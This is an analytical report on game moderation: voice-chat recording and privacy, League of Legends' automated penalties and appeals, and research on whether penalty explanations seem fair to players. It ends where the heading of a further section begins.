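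Mercer (2026), in *Activision Patent Trains NPC Trash Talk on Player Voice Chat*, points out that press coverage doesn't explain how players would consent, and that no one has confirmed a plan to use the system in a game. Many patented ideas never become products. The idea isn't new, since eXputer's *Activision Games May Feature NPCs That Use AI-Generated Audio Reactions For Realism* described an earlier Activision patent document with the same title. There is no evidence that Activision would use its moderation recordings for this system.

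Still, the application shows that ordinary conversation has commercial value. A company that only moderates voice chat has reason to keep abusive clips and delete the rest, but if it also teaches characters to banter, it has reason to keep the harmless speech. Under the GDPR, a company that recorded voice chat to deal with abuse would have to show that training characters was compatible with that purpose, or find a new legal ground. Similar disputes have already reached the courts outside gaming. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* describes a suit in which journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators accuse Google of training voice products on voiceprints taken from their recordings.

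### Do companies need the recordings?

Riot mainly justifies recording by saying it needs "clear evidence" before it penalises anyone. *Riot Games Adds Vivox Voice Chat to VALORANT*, published by Unity, which supplies Valorant's voice service, also says that bad behaviour can be difficult to prove afterwards. Unlike typed chat, speech leaves no record unless someone makes one. Without audio, a report is one player's word against another's. Pappas quotes figures from Riot in which only 13 million of 120 million reports, about 11%, were actionable.

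The argument is strong for speech that someone has reported. It justifies keeping audio until the time for reporting has passed, and longer if there is a dispute. Recording players to train a model, as Riot did in 2022, and analysing conversations that nobody complained about need a separate justification.

Accused players should also be able to see the evidence against them. In 2021 Riot talked about giving penalised players access to the data and using it to explain penalties. Players who now request their account data may find transcripts of reported conversations. If the software misheard a player, the transcript contains the same mistake and doesn't help them much.

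The best argument for scanning unreported speech is that victims rarely report some harms. Pappas names child predation and radicalisation, where the victim may not realise what is happening until it is too late. The argument is stronger for Roblox than for Valorant, and stronger for grooming than for insults, which targets usually notice at once. It can support scanning on a children's platform without supporting it in every shooter.

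Companies also reassure players that only reported or flagged clips are reviewed. That may be true of routine human review, but software has to analyse a clip before it can flag it, and Roblox's classifier covers all voice chat. People also listened to speech to label it for training. Automatic analysis is less intrusive than a stranger listening, but it can still lead to a penalty. Psychology of Games cites research suggesting that people behave better when told that someone is watching, and the same effect could make friends more guarded in harmless conversation.

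Moderators who hear only flagged clips never find false negatives, but finding enough of them to measure recall would take little extra listening. With Roblox's English error rates, about one unflagged clip in 97 contains a missed violation, so moderators who listened to some 4,900 random unflagged clips would find about 50 violations. At 15 seconds each, those clips add up to about 20 hours of audio, compared with the 29,000 hours that people labelled to train the classifier. Privacy is therefore a weak excuse for not measuring recall, at least for a company that has already used players' speech on that scale.

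### Designs that collect less

| Design | What the company receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis on the player's device | Only clips that the software flags | Players can tamper with the software |
| Rolling buffer on the device | Only a clip that someone attaches to a report | Misses abuse that nobody reports |
| Short buffer on the company's servers | All speech, for a day or so | The company holds everyone's conversations for that time |
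| Recording only after a report | Later speech of the reported player | Misses the remark that prompted the report |
| Sampling | Speech from a chosen share of players or matches | Misses abuse outside the sample |

Analysing speech on players' devices keeps harmless speech from reaching the company. This seems technically feasible for small models, because Roblox's 2024 classifier processed speech 20 times faster than people produce it, although it ran on Roblox's own servers. Roblox's current model is more than six times as large. Cheaters could disable software that monitors their own microphones, but listeners' devices could analyse the speech they receive instead. Abusers could also copy the model and practise evading it. Roblox seems to consider this risk acceptable, since it has published its classifier, which people have downloaded more than 70,000 times.

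The company would still learn nothing about the clips that the software did not flag. To measure false negatives, it would need some players to agree to share random clips.

A rolling buffer keeps only the last few minutes of conversation on the device and continuously overwrites them. Sony uses one on the PlayStation 5, where a player reporting someone in a voice party can attach a short clip from the last five minutes. Sony receives no speech until a player complains. It also receives less context than EA, which gets the whole round from both players, so a reporter could choose a clip that omits their own provocation. Requiring the clip to include the preceding minute would reduce this problem.

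Riot's 24-hour server buffer gives the company a copy that players can't alter, and gives victims time to calm down before they file a report. But it also exposes everyone's speech for a day to employees, hackers and any new purpose the company adopts. If most players report abuse during or soon after a match, Riot could probably shorten the period without losing many cases. It could test this by comparing report times with match times.

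A company that starts recording only after a report protects the privacy of everyone except the reported player, but it misses the original insult. Riot's 2021 plan to evaluate speech "when a report" arrived therefore depended on recording everyone first. Delayed recording can work against persistent offenders, because the company can record a player's microphone for the next few matches after several independent reports. It should tell the player about the recording, and that warning alone may stop the abuse.

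Sampling reduces the amount of speech a company analyses. The bandit algorithm tested on Call of Duty data caught most of the flagged abuse while monitoring under a third of player-matches. It selects players it predicts will be abusive, so it monitors some players far more than others. A purely random sample finds less abuse but treats players equally, and it is the only one of these designs that gives an unbiased estimate of how much abuse the system misses.

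## League of Legends: automated penalties and players' search for reasons

Players can be left wondering why they were penalised even when the company has detailed evidence against them. League of Legends is a good case for studying this problem because Riot Games has for years shown penalised players their own chat logs, and players have argued about those logs in public. In each match, two teams of five, usually strangers, try to destroy each other's base. Repeated deaths by one player make the opponents stronger, so a careless player can spoil the match for four teammates, who tend to complain in chat.

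### The Tribunal

Riot first asked players to judge each other. When a player had collected enough reports, Riot opened a case on a website called the Tribunal. Other players read the chat log, the match results and the reporters' comments, then voted to punish or pardon, and Riot set the penalty. For a time, Riot also rewarded voters with a little in-game currency when they sided with the majority, which gave them a reason to guess how others would vote.

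The votes created a collection of decided cases, which Blackburn and Kwak (2014) used in *STFU NOOB!* to test whether software could predict the verdicts. They gathered more than 10 million reports about 1.46 million players and trained a classifier on the chat, the players' performance and the reports. It did well on cases where the voters had agreed overwhelmingly, and it also worked in regions other than the one it was trained on.

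This supports automating the clear cases more than the close votes. The classifier learned what most voters thought, so it would copy any mistake they shared. Its training cases also involved only players with many reports. Among ordinary players, who break the rules less often, a larger share of its guilty verdicts would be wrong.

According to *Punishment and Its Discontents* (Kou, 2021), the Tribunal ran from 2011 to 2014. An automated system followed. In its *Account Penalties and Enforcement FAQ* (2025), Riot Games says it won't bring the Tribunal back because voting doesn't scale to the hundreds of thousands of accounts it acts on, and because it doesn't want to name and shame offenders. Riot gave these reasons 11 years after the Tribunal closed, so they may not be why it closed.

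If 20 players voted on each of 300,000 cases and every vote took two minutes, the voting would take 200,000 hours. Volunteers might do that work, but slowly, and in the Call of Duty data quick penalties reduced later reports more than delayed ones did. The problem of scale arises only if players decide every case. They could still vote on a few thousand randomly chosen penalties a year, and Riot would learn how often they disagree with its software.

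### What triggers a penalty

Riot first tested automated penalties in North America. After a player was reported, software evaluated the chat log, chose a penalty and emailed the offending text to the player, according to PC Gamer's *League of Legends introduces automated 'player reform' system*. Riot's staff planned to check the first few thousand cases. Kou and Gui's *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) reports that by 2019 the software decided alone, and support staff rarely reviewed a case, and only after the player contacted them.

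Players can file a report before, during or up to five days after a match, and one report is enough to start a review. The software then examines the match data, the chat log and the accused player's report history, as Riot Games explains on its help page about reporting. According to Riot's *Instant Feedback System FAQ*, players receive their penalty within 15 minutes of the match's end. Riot gives less weight to reports from people who often file false ones.

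Riot's help page gives different impressions of how many reports a ban takes. In one answer, Riot says a single report can be enough if the offence is severe. In another, about appeals, it justifies its reluctance to lift bans by saying that a ban probably followed numerous reports and a clear pattern. Sheep Esports' *Phroxzon encourages players to report bad behavior* quotes a Riot designer known as Phroxzon, who told players that reports of sabotage do nothing on their own but add to the evidence when the detection system flags someone.

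Repeated offences bring harsher penalties, and descriptions of the steps differ.

| Description | Steps, from mildest to harshest |
|---|---|
| Kou, 2021 | Chat restriction for 10 matches; for 25 matches; two-week suspension; permanent ban |
| Kou and colleagues, 2024 | Warning; chat restriction; 7-day suspension; 14-day suspension; permanent ban |
| Riot's help page on notices, 2026 | Chat restriction; two-week suspension; permanent ban |

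Players can receive a harsher penalty for severe abuse without going through the earlier steps. In March 2026, with patch 26.5, Riot began to ban players from the game for severely abusive chat instead of only banning them from chat, according to Riot Games' */dev* post. The help page had already listed suspensions for verbal abuse before the change, so players who relied on it would have misunderstood how Riot penalised abusive chat.

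Since 19 November 2025, Riot has applied a penalty on one account to every other account it is confident belongs to the same person.

### Notices and appeals in 2026

When a penalised player logs in, a notice takes over the game's launcher. For chat offences, it includes the chat log, which the player can copy and share, according to Riot Games' *In-Client Penalty Notifications FAQ*. A permanently banned player can log in only to read the notice. Once a temporary penalty ends, the player can no longer open its notice. This matters because Riot counts old penalties when it sets new ones, and a player who didn't copy the text has little evidence to dispute an earlier mistake.

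Penalties for sabotage come with weaker explanations than penalties for chat, where a log lets players reread what they typed. In November 2026 the streamer Thebausffs received a three-day suspension during a live broadcast, after a match with three kills and 18 deaths. According to Kicevski (2026), in *Thebausffs' League of Legends Accounts Are All Temporarily Suspended*, the notice cited player reports and an automated system. It gave the offence as idling, giving up early, or otherwise hurting the team's chances, and the wording Kicevski reports doesn't specify which.

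The same streamer's bans show why sabotage is hard for software to judge. He is known for playing the character Sion in a way that trades frequent deaths for heavy damage. Riot once banned him for it and reversed the ban after a backlash, according to Sportskeeda's *League of Legends streamer Thebausffs gets banned, then unbanned following backlash*. Mark Yetter, a developer at Riot, said at the time that automated detection does 90% of the work, that it sometimes produces false positives, and that support staff correct them. Riot lifted another of his bans after an hour, although he had died 17 times to little effect and some fans thought he deserved the ban, according to Mein-MMO's *Pro player banned in League of Legends, fans say*. An unknown player with an equally odd style has no audience to protest and must rely on the support form.

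*Riot is quietly rewriting how League handles trolls* (Smith, 2026) reports Riot's claims that its newer sabotage detection is 99.95% accurate and that Riot now issues ten times as many daily bans as before. The accuracy figure is as hard to interpret as Faceit's 99%. If it means that 99.95% of bans are correct, 50 of every 100,000 bans are wrong. If it means that the system clears 99.95% of innocent players in each match, then with ten players per match, about one match in 200 contains a wrong flag.

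Players who think a penalty is wrong can send a support ticket. Riot warns them that it rarely lifts penalties and never lifts correct ones. Its help pages don't give the number of appeals or the share that succeed. A low success rate could mean that the system is very accurate or that reviewers trust the software too readily.

People who file reports now see the name of the player Riot punished and the reason, according to Spilled's *Riot Games now shows names of banned players*. This is a partial step towards the naming that Riot criticises in the Tribunal, though only people who reported the player see this information.

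### Players who explain penalties to each other

Kou and Gui studied how punished players make sense of an automated decision. They started with interviews but stopped after six because the players couldn't remember the details of penalties more than a month old. Instead, they collected 112 discussion threads with 3,970 comments from Riot's forum in January and February 2019 and sorted the ideas in them into categories. Riot closed the forum in March 2020.

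Many players asked whether what they had typed was really against the rules. One who had called a character a "braindead monkey" considered this mild, but another player disagreed. Someone who had repeated a hateful remark back at the person who made it posted the whole chat log and asked if a suspension was fair. The reply was that it was, because repeating hate speech spreads it. In such exchanges, other players judged the messages as a moderator might have, and they often agreed with the automated penalty.

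Others asked how the system worked. One player complained that it looked for forbidden words and ignored context. Another disagreed, giving the example of Thornmail, an item in the game that reflects damage back at the attacker. Telling a teammate "you will kill yourself on his Thornmail" is advice, and this player was sure that the software could recognise it as such. Nobody in the thread could check, because Riot has not released technical details of how the software reaches its decisions or chooses a penalty.

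Some of the players' theories can be compared with Riot's later help pages.

| What players told each other in 2019 | What Riot's help pages say |
|---|---|
| News of a penalty reaches the reporter within about 15 minutes | Riot penalises players within 15 minutes of the match's end |
| Reporting harmless swearing makes your future reports worthless | Riot trusts players less if they keep filing false reports |
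| A ban takes bad behaviour in at least three matches | Severe abuse can lead straight to a suspension or permanent ban |
| An account has a clean record again after about nine months | Good behaviour repairs an account's standing, but Riot gives no timetable |

The theory about three matches was wrong even then, or very soon afterwards, since severe offences could bypass all warnings under the Riot support page that Kou quoted in the 2021 study. In the thread about the nine months, another player called the claim "dangerously untrue" and said there was no fixed time. A newcomer reading that thread would have found both answers stated confidently, with no way to tell which was right.

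The remaining questions were about what to do next. Players who thought their penalty was a mistake learned that they could contact support but shouldn't expect much. Those who accepted the penalty got practical advice, such as turning off the opposing team's messages to avoid being provoked.

Kou and Gui argue from this that an explanation is something people work out together, and that Riot should take part, for instance by hosting open discussions about the system. The threads do show a demand for this, but the researchers didn't try to measure whether the players' explanations changed anyone's behaviour. The players who gave explanations also had no duty to be accurate. A company that leaves the job to volunteers saves money, but the volunteers' mistakes harm the punished player.

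### How players see permanent bans

For the study of permanent bans, Kou collected 197 threads with 7,142 comments in August 2020 from the game's main forum on Reddit, and found that players discussed the penalty in five ways. Some considered it a deserved punishment, like a café owner turning away a customer who abuses others. A second group thought it cleansed the community of a few people who were beyond reform, and one of them cited a Riot figure that only the most toxic 0.06% of players received such bans. A third discussed the ban as business, since Riot loses a customer but may sell to the same person again on a new account. A fourth said that it merely moved abusive players around, and a fifth complained that nobody outside Riot could tell how the company decided on bans.

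Kou concludes that the permanent ban creates a stereotype of the "most toxic player" more than it disciplines players. Players' comments support the claim about the stereotype, but determining whether bans discipline anyone would require records of what banned players did afterwards. Kou had only what people wrote, including a claim by one player with two permanent bans to have behaved well for months.

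The stereotype also fits badly with Riot's account of who causes disruption. According to Simulation Daily, Phroxzon attributed 95% of it to players whose outlook is generally positive or neutral, such as people having a bad day. Both figures can be right, since a tiny group may receive permanent bans while ordinary players cause most of the disruption. In that case, banning the worst players would not stop most of the disruption, and the other offenders need to understand what they did.

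Riot's linking of accounts addresses the complaint that banned players return on new accounts. One player in Kou's data described losing to a far stronger opponent who was using a new account because the old one was banned. If linking works, it makes evading a ban this way much harder. It also makes false positives more harmful, because a mistaken ban on one account now shuts the player out of all of them. To link accounts, Riot has to work out which ones belong to the same person. The company says it doesn't rely on a shared internet address alone, so that people in one household or internet café aren't mistaken for the same player, but it doesn't name its other methods.

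### Why penalties feel unfair

*Community Begins Where Moderation Ends* (Kou, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the three studies, categorised and counted what punished players write. The researchers searched the subreddit for 26 terms such as "chat restricted" and found 1,204 threads from 2021 about players' experience of penalties. They kept threads with at least three comments, drew a random sample, removed uninformative entries and coded 640 posts and comments by punished players. Each entry could be placed in several categories.

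| What punished players wrote | Share of 640 entries |
|---|---|
| Described the circumstances | 35% |
| Called the penalty unfair | 28% |
| Asked for information about penalties | 22% |
| Complained about the moderation system or the game | 17% |
| Explained or reflected on their own behaviour | 15% |
| Blamed the game's toxic culture | 6% |
| Disagreed with other players' replies | 5% |
| Expressed anger, sadness or similar feelings | 3% |

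So most entries didn't call the penalty unfair. But the table counts entries rather than players, so a player who objected once and then answered five replies would appear mostly under other headings.

**Missing provocation.** Punished players often wrote that others had started it. One had called teammates losers after being told to kill themselves. Riot's notice quotes the punished player's lines. Riot judges each reported player separately and doesn't accept retaliation as an excuse. The rule is defensible because a quarrel between two players spoils the match for the other eight, whoever began it. But it treats a player who snaps under abuse the same as one who came to abuse others, and if nobody reports the provoker, only the player who snapped is penalised.

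Context can excuse a remark or change its meaning, but Riot's rule covers only excuses. The warning about Thornmail isn't abuse, though someone who reads it without knowing what was happening in the game could easily think it was. A log of one player's messages is therefore fair evidence in "you started it too" cases but poor evidence when a remark has a double meaning, which is also when the software is most likely to be wrong.

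One player admitted deserving a penalty for calling someone a degenerate, but concluded that the system was broken because the same word had gone unpunished in many earlier matches. A simpler explanation is that the system reviews chat only after a report, so someone who uses the same insult in ten matches and is reported in two will face a review at most twice. A perfectly consistent classifier would produce the same pattern, but a player who doesn't know how reports work sees only that Riot punished one insult and ignored the rest.

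Players also compared abuse in chat with sabotage. One, suspended for calling a teammate an ape, sent Riot a video of a teammate wasting an escape move by using it to jump into the enemy team. Support replied that deliberate sabotage is harder to tell from a bad match. The reply was accurate, but the player who typed the insult was penalised and the teammate in the video apparently wasn't. Riot has since increased its bans for sabotage, and since May 2026 a team can vote to end a badly sabotaged match without losing rank, according to *Patch 26.10 Lets League of Legends Players End Ruined Games Early* (David, 2026). The complaint from 2021 is probably less justified now.

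Some players also suspect Riot of favouring famous players. Days before the November suspension, one complained on X that Thebausffs could finish a match with two kills and 22 deaths without receiving even a 30-minute lock because Riot had exempted his account. The suspension is good evidence against a blanket exemption, but the quick reversals of his earlier bans make the suspicion understandable.

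The chat log shows what the player typed, but a player in Kou's study pointed out that it didn't mark the lines the system found offensive, and suggested highlighting them. Another replied that this would give players more to argue about with support. Riot may share that worry, and may also worry that abusers would learn exactly where the limit lies. Both risks seem small. Abusers would have to be penalised each time they learned something about the limit, and a dispute about one marked line would take support staff less time than a dispute about a whole match.

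### Who complains in public

Some players who complained had clearly broken the rules. One admitted trying a cheating script while asking Riot to shorten a permanent ban, and others quoted their own slurs. Players in the 2024 sample also received replies endorsing the penalty, and Kou, Ma and Gui's team found that peers on the forum offered useful criticism, information and practical advice. Treating every complaint as a sign of error would therefore overestimate false positives.

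Forum posts also come from a small and unusual share of penalised players. Kou and Gui cite a Riot report that about 5% of players were penalised. If League had only 10 million players, that would be 500,000 people, compared with 1,204 threads on the subreddit in a year. Players who accept a chat restriction have little reason to write about it. The 2024 study also dropped threads with fewer than three comments, which probably favoured cases that people wanted to argue about.

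The selection also misses some players who were wrongly banned. Kou and Gui note that a penalty for toxic behaviour carries a stigma, which can keep people silent even if they did nothing wrong. Some wrongly banned players will have left the game without posting, and others will have had no further reason to complain after support lifted their penalty.

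## Tests of whether explanations make penalties seem fair

In *Transparency, Fairness, and Coping*, Ma, Li and Kou (2023) surveyed 291 adults in the United States who had received a penalty in an online multiplayer game, and asked how open and fair it had seemed. A survey can reach penalised players who never post on a forum. In an experiment reported in *Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games*, Holland, Sparrow and colleagues (2026) showed players six explanations of an automated temporary ban and compared their reactions. Both studies measured opinions of penalties, not whether the penalties were correct.

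### A survey of 291 penalised players

Ma and colleagues recruited participants in May 2022 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They received 432 responses and kept the 291 that were complete and passed two attention checks. Each participant ticked the kinds of penalty they had received, and the survey software picked one at random to ask about. This stopped people from choosing the penalty they resented most. Of the players kept, 138 answered about a restriction such as a chat ban, about 120 about a temporary ban, 20 about a permanent ban and 11 about the removal of content or items. League of Legends was the most common game, with 41 players. The survey covered penalties in general, so some may have been for cheating rather than toxic behaviour.

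Most players remembered a notification, and most remembered an explanation.

| | Notified | Not notified | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 204 | 7 | 6 | 217 |
| Not explained | 26 | 20 | 2 | 48 |
| Not sure | 18 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 248 | 29 | 14 | 291 |

Seven players received an explanation without a notification, and many of them found the reason for their penalty only when they tried to log in.

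Participants rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements people tend to answer alike and treats each group as one underlying attitude. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships at once. They used it to compare the attitudes of players who had and hadn't received an explanation, holding constant the type of penalty and whether the player had received a notification. For this analysis, they excluded the only player who had answered about a warning.

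They measured four kinds of fairness. The last column gives β, the estimated difference that an explanation made.

| Kind of fairness | Meaning | A statement that players rated, paraphrased | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome fairness | The penalty fits the offence | The game gave me the punishments I deserved | 0.77 |
| Procedural justice | The company decides impartially and consistently | The game collects accurate and complete information before deciding | 0.65 |
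| Retributive justice | Offenders should suffer in proportion to what they did | Convicted players deserve a penalty | 0.48 |
| Restorative justice | Offenders and the company agree again on shared values | Players and the game need to reaffirm their agreement on the rules | 0.36 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The β values are probably in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If so, 0.77 means the average player who got an explanation considered the outcome fairer than about 78% of the players who didn't get one did.

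The results for outcome and procedural fairness are the most relevant to moderation, because the other two scales mostly measure views about justice in general. The researchers deliberately worded the statements on those two scales to refer to "the convicted players", because people may be reluctant to say that they themselves deserved punishment. But someone can believe that offenders deserve penalties and still consider their own a mistake. Scores for restorative justice and outcome fairness had a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

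Explanations had an even larger association with perceived transparency, at 1.54, against about 0.54 for notifications. Much of this is true by definition, because people who had just reported receiving an explanation would naturally agree with one of the transparency scale's five statements, that the player had been told the reason for the penalty. Another of the statements was that the player had been notified. The fairness results are less circular, and the researchers removed a procedural statement about whether the game clarifies its decisions because the answers overlapped with transparency.

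### What the survey can't establish

The players with and without explanations may have differed in other ways. A company that explains its penalties may also investigate more carefully and so penalise players more fairly. Clear offences are also easier to explain than doubtful ones. Perceived fairness could also affect whether players remember an explanation, since a player who accepts a penalty may remember the reason for it, while one who is still angry may say they never got a proper reason. Ma and colleagues relied on the kind of memories that had proved too vague when Kou and Gui tried to interview League players.

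Notification alone made no significant difference to any kind of perceived fairness. That is plausible, because a message saying only that an account is suspended gives the player nothing to judge. But the evidence is weak. Among players who were sure they had received no explanation, 26 had received a notification and 20 hadn't. A comparison of groups that small is likely to detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The full model also uses the other players' answers, but few of those players had gone without a notification.

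The severity of the penalty made no significant difference either. Ma and colleagues suggest that players pay little attention to how harsh a penalty is because they are used to companies whose decisions they can't challenge and have come to regard toxicity as normal. A simpler explanation is that the study may have missed a difference because it compared every other penalty with content removal, which only 11 players had answered about. Another is that a harsh penalty may seem as fair as a mild one if it follows a worse offence.

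The surveyed players also reported what they did or would do after a penalty. Those who had received an explanation were more inclined towards problem-focused coping, which here meant analysing the penalty and planning to behave better (β = 0.55). This link disappeared when the researchers added perceived transparency to the model. They concluded that explanations make moderation more transparent, which encourages players to address the problem. But the transparency scale includes questions about explanations, so it measures nearly the same thing as whether players received one.

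In a second model, Ma and colleagues tested which attitudes were associated with which responses. Players who scored higher on retributive justice, restorative justice or transparency were more likely to plan improvements. Players who considered their own penalty fair were not, after accounting for the other attitudes. Outcome and procedural fairness had a correlation of 0.76, so the model may not have separated their effects well. Players who thought the procedure was fair were less likely to ask other people for help and more likely to wait for the penalty to pass. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that these players treated the penalty as routine. That would reduce the work of the company's support staff, but it doesn't show that players reformed, and the researchers had no records of how anyone played afterwards.

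Research outside games points in a similar direction. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people considered automated decisions less fair than human ones, but explanations significantly narrowed the gap.

### Six explanations of one kind of ban

Ma and colleagues studied explanations that players had happened to receive, so they couldn't determine what a good explanation contains. Holland and colleagues compared explanations directly. *Explaining Toxicity in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and Smith, 2025) had set out the plan for the experiment a year earlier. Adult players would read fictional penalty notices, rate them on several measures of fairness and answer open questions. Each would see more than one version, so the researchers could compare the same person's reactions to them.

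The plan drew on explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show people how a model reached its result. It distinguished three types of explanation. Applied to the message "uninstall, you worthless idiot", they would look roughly like this:

| Type | What the player would see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The chat log with the message in it | The player has to work out which words broke the rules |
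| Counterfactual | An edited message that would have been acceptable, such as "uninstall, you careless player" | Replacing words changes what the message means |
| Attribution | The original message with "worthless" and "idiot" highlighted, because they raised the score most | It shows which words the model reacted to, but not which rule applies |

Games already use referential explanations, and the researchers' example was Riot's penalty notice in League of Legends. Counterfactuals are popular in research on automated decisions because they tell people what would have to change without revealing how the model works. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that another $10,000 of income would have been enough for the loan. This works well for a number such as income, but a sentence has no single nearest acceptable version, and a player may object that the suggested rewording isn't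 what they wanted to say. Attribution avoids these problems by identifying what was wrong without proposing a replacement. It resembles the highlighted chat log that a penalised League player had asked for.

The plan also included three ways of delivering each type. A notice could be static, as in current games; conversational, with a chatbot built on a large language model answering the player's questions; or explorative, letting players type other messages and see how the classifier judged them. An explorative notice would show players which messages the classifier flags and which it allows, but it would also let an abuser try out insults until one got through. Holland, Sparrow and Smith questioned whether conversational explanations would work for penalised players, who may not want to cooperate. Such explanations have worked in areas such as medical diagnosis, where the person and the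 system have the same goal.

Three types of explanation and three ways of delivering them make nine combinations, but the finished experiment tested six explanations, so the researchers must have changed or cut back the plan. They measured how fair players found the ban and how they responded to it emotionally, and analysed the themes in their comments.

The techniques from explainable AI brought only minor benefits over the best kind of explanation that games already use. The important factor was whether an explanation included evidence, which Holland and colleagues describe as "fundamental" to perceived fairness and to how players feel about the decision. Their four themes reflect players' competing ideas about what an explanation is for and what moderation should do.

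A likely reason for the small benefit is that penalised players care most about whether the company has the facts right, and the evidence lets them check that. How strongly "idiot" affected the score matters less to someone who can see that they typed it. Highlighting should help more when the log is long or the offending remark is borderline, and much less with an ironic "nice shot", where neither word is offensive by itself.

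These techniques can also make moderation more accurate, even if they have little or no effect on how fair players consider the notice. If highlighting shows that a classifier reacted to the word "gay" in a player's description of himself, the reviewer of an appeal can recognise the mistake at once.

Experiments with fictional notices could make evidence look more persuasive than it would be after a real ban. Participants who imagine a ban don't lose their account or remember the match. A banned player does both, and may know that the log leaves out a teammate's provocation or the event that a remark referred to. Participants who read several versions of a notice also see when one lacks evidence, while a penalised player sees only one version.

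### Why players distrust the system behind the notice

A notice can explain one decision, but players also have opinions about the company and its software. For *Towards Ethical AI Moderation in Multiplayer Games*, Sparrow, Galwey and colleagues (2024) held two expert workshops and interviewed 26 players and games industry workers, then summarised the views they heard as four images of AI moderation.

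Some participants compared AI moderation to an unreliable police force, which enforces the rules and may make games safer but also makes mistakes, works in secret and could overreach. Others compared it to an uncaring judge that hands out punishments. They disagreed about whether a judge without emotions is more consistent than a human one, and many found both its reasoning and the appeal process unclear. A third comparison was to an unscrupulous governor, which imposes rules from above and may have a hidden agenda. People from the industry debated who should design such systems. The most favourable comparison was to an untiring assistant, which can work through endless abuse but should leave important decisions to human moderators.

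An explanation with evidence addresses the complaint that the reasoning behind a penalty is unclear. It does little for players who think the moderation system makes too many mistakes, because one notice can't show how often the system is wrong. Those players would need published error rates. An explanation also wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they serve.

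Other studies have found the same mixture of views. In *It depends on where AI is used* (2026), a study of players' attitudes to AI in games, participants said AI moderation was logical and consistent in most cases. They also worried that it would misjudge cases, be biased against certain groups of players, and fail to understand sarcasm and slang, and they wanted people and AI to share the work. Romhányi (2026), in *Technologies of Social Safety and Moderation in Multiplayer Online Games*, found scepticism and distrust among players, and complaints about a lack of transparency. A few dozen interviews are meant to reveal the range of views, so none of these studies can show how common each view is among players in general.

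The researchers who collected the four images also looked for alternatives. A poster from their project, also titled *Towards Ethical AI Moderation in Multiplayer Games*, describes four design workshops, including a pilot, with participants ranging from experienced players to specialists in AI policy and ethics. The participants invented metaphors for AI moderation, then sketched systems on worksheets with questions about the users and the interface. Their ideas gave AI four roles, as a teacher, a guardian, an advocate or an upstander, meaning a bystander who steps in to help. These roles shift attention from punishing an offender to helping the people in the match. Romhányi similarly favours AI that mediates during play, provided it is transparent, protects privacy and leaves players in control.

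Software that teaches players instead of muting them can still make false positives. Interrupting a harmless joke with a lesson on respect is the same error as muting the speaker, though it harms the player less. The poster also recommends clear explanations, less data collection, tools that take the diversity of players into account, and human judgement for complex cases. Clear explanations can conflict with collecting less data, because the company has to store the evidence that makes an explanation persuasive.

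### What reporters believe

Players who file reports also judge whether the same decisions are fair. Yin and colleagues studied these players using a psychological theory in which people's motivation to do something depends on how much they value the result and how likely they think it is. Most of the 98 people they surveyed were experienced players, and 62 had played games for more than ten years. They then held 19 interviews to explore the reasons behind the survey answers.

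Participants valued what reports could achieve, but many doubted that their own would have any effect. Yin and colleagues trace this doubt to the developer's reputation, how much the reporting process reveals, and whether the community's norms match the reporter's own. Players have less reason to report again if they distrust the company, get no answer, or play in a community where everyone seems to accept abuse.

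Many moderation systems still act only after a player files a report, so if victims stop reporting, the systems miss more abuse. Penalised players would then have better grounds to complain that others got away with the same insult.

A company's reputation also limits what a better notice can achieve. If reporters judge the company's decisions in light of its past behaviour, penalised players probably do too, so an honest explanation from a company they distrust may not persuade them. Players may also accept a weak explanation from a company they trust without checking it.

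Players who report others also need explanations, but of a different kind. A penalised player can compare a chat log with their own memory, while a reporter usually learns only whether the company acted, and perhaps against whom. Explaining why the company took no action would help reporters understand its rules, but telling them everything about a penalty would expose the other player's record.

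### Seeming fair and being fair

Perceived fairness is a player's opinion of a decision, and it often differs from actual fairness. Actual fairness depends on whether the player broke the rule, whether others receive the same penalty for the same offence, and whether the company corrects its mistakes.

A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong decision. A company might penalise a League of Legends player for the friendly warning "you will kill yourself on his Thornmail". If the notice cited the rule against encouraging self-harm and quoted the exact words, the case would look complete to a reader who doesn't know the game. Large language models make such notices easier to produce, because they can write a fluent justification for almost any decision.

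Accurate quotations can also mislead by leaving out context. *Banned for Being* (2023), by the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, describes players from marginalised groups whom companies banned for responding to harassment. A notice quoting only such a player's reply would be accurate but would omit the harassment that prompted it.

A correct penalty can also feel unjust. A player who typed a slur may resent the ban because opponents did the same without consequence, or because all their friends talk that way. Better wording won't change that view. Individual players also can't notice every real injustice. If a classifier wrongly flags one group of players three times as often as another, each player in that group sees only their own penalty, and the notice can look reasonable even though the system treats the group unfairly.

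Problems can arise if a company improves its penalty notices only by asking whether players consider them fair. Suppose, as an invented example, that it issues 1,000 penalties, 100 of them mistaken, and that everyone who rejects the explanation appeals.

| Notice | Correctly penalised players who accept it | Wrongly penalised players who accept it | All who accept it | Mistakes that reach an appeal |
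|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the rule only | 70% | 70% | 700 | 30 |
| Shows the evidence | 80% | 30% | 750 | 70 |
| Gives a polished justification | 85% | 85% | 850 | 15 |

The polished justification would easily score higher than the notice with evidence on a survey of perceived fairness, but it would leave 85 of the 100 mistakes uncorrected because it persuades innocent players as well as guilty ones. The notice with evidence exposes far more mistakes. It also gives moderators more work, with 250 appeals against 150, but 28% of those appeals are justified, compared with 10% for the polished notice. A good explanation widens the gap between how guilty and innocent players respond, making the guilty more likely to accept a penalty and the innocent more likely to dispute it.

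Neither study measured this gap. Ma and colleagues didn't know which of their participants' penalties were deserved. The finding that evidence matters most to players is still encouraging, because evidence is the part of a notice that an innocent player can check.

Occasionally someone outside the game company decides whether a penalty was right. Co (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Player Sues EA for Allegedly Wrongfully Banning Their Account*, reported that a player sued EA over a permanent ban and won. Few players will go to court over a game, so the accuracy of most bans depends on the company's own checks.

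### What a field trial would have to measure

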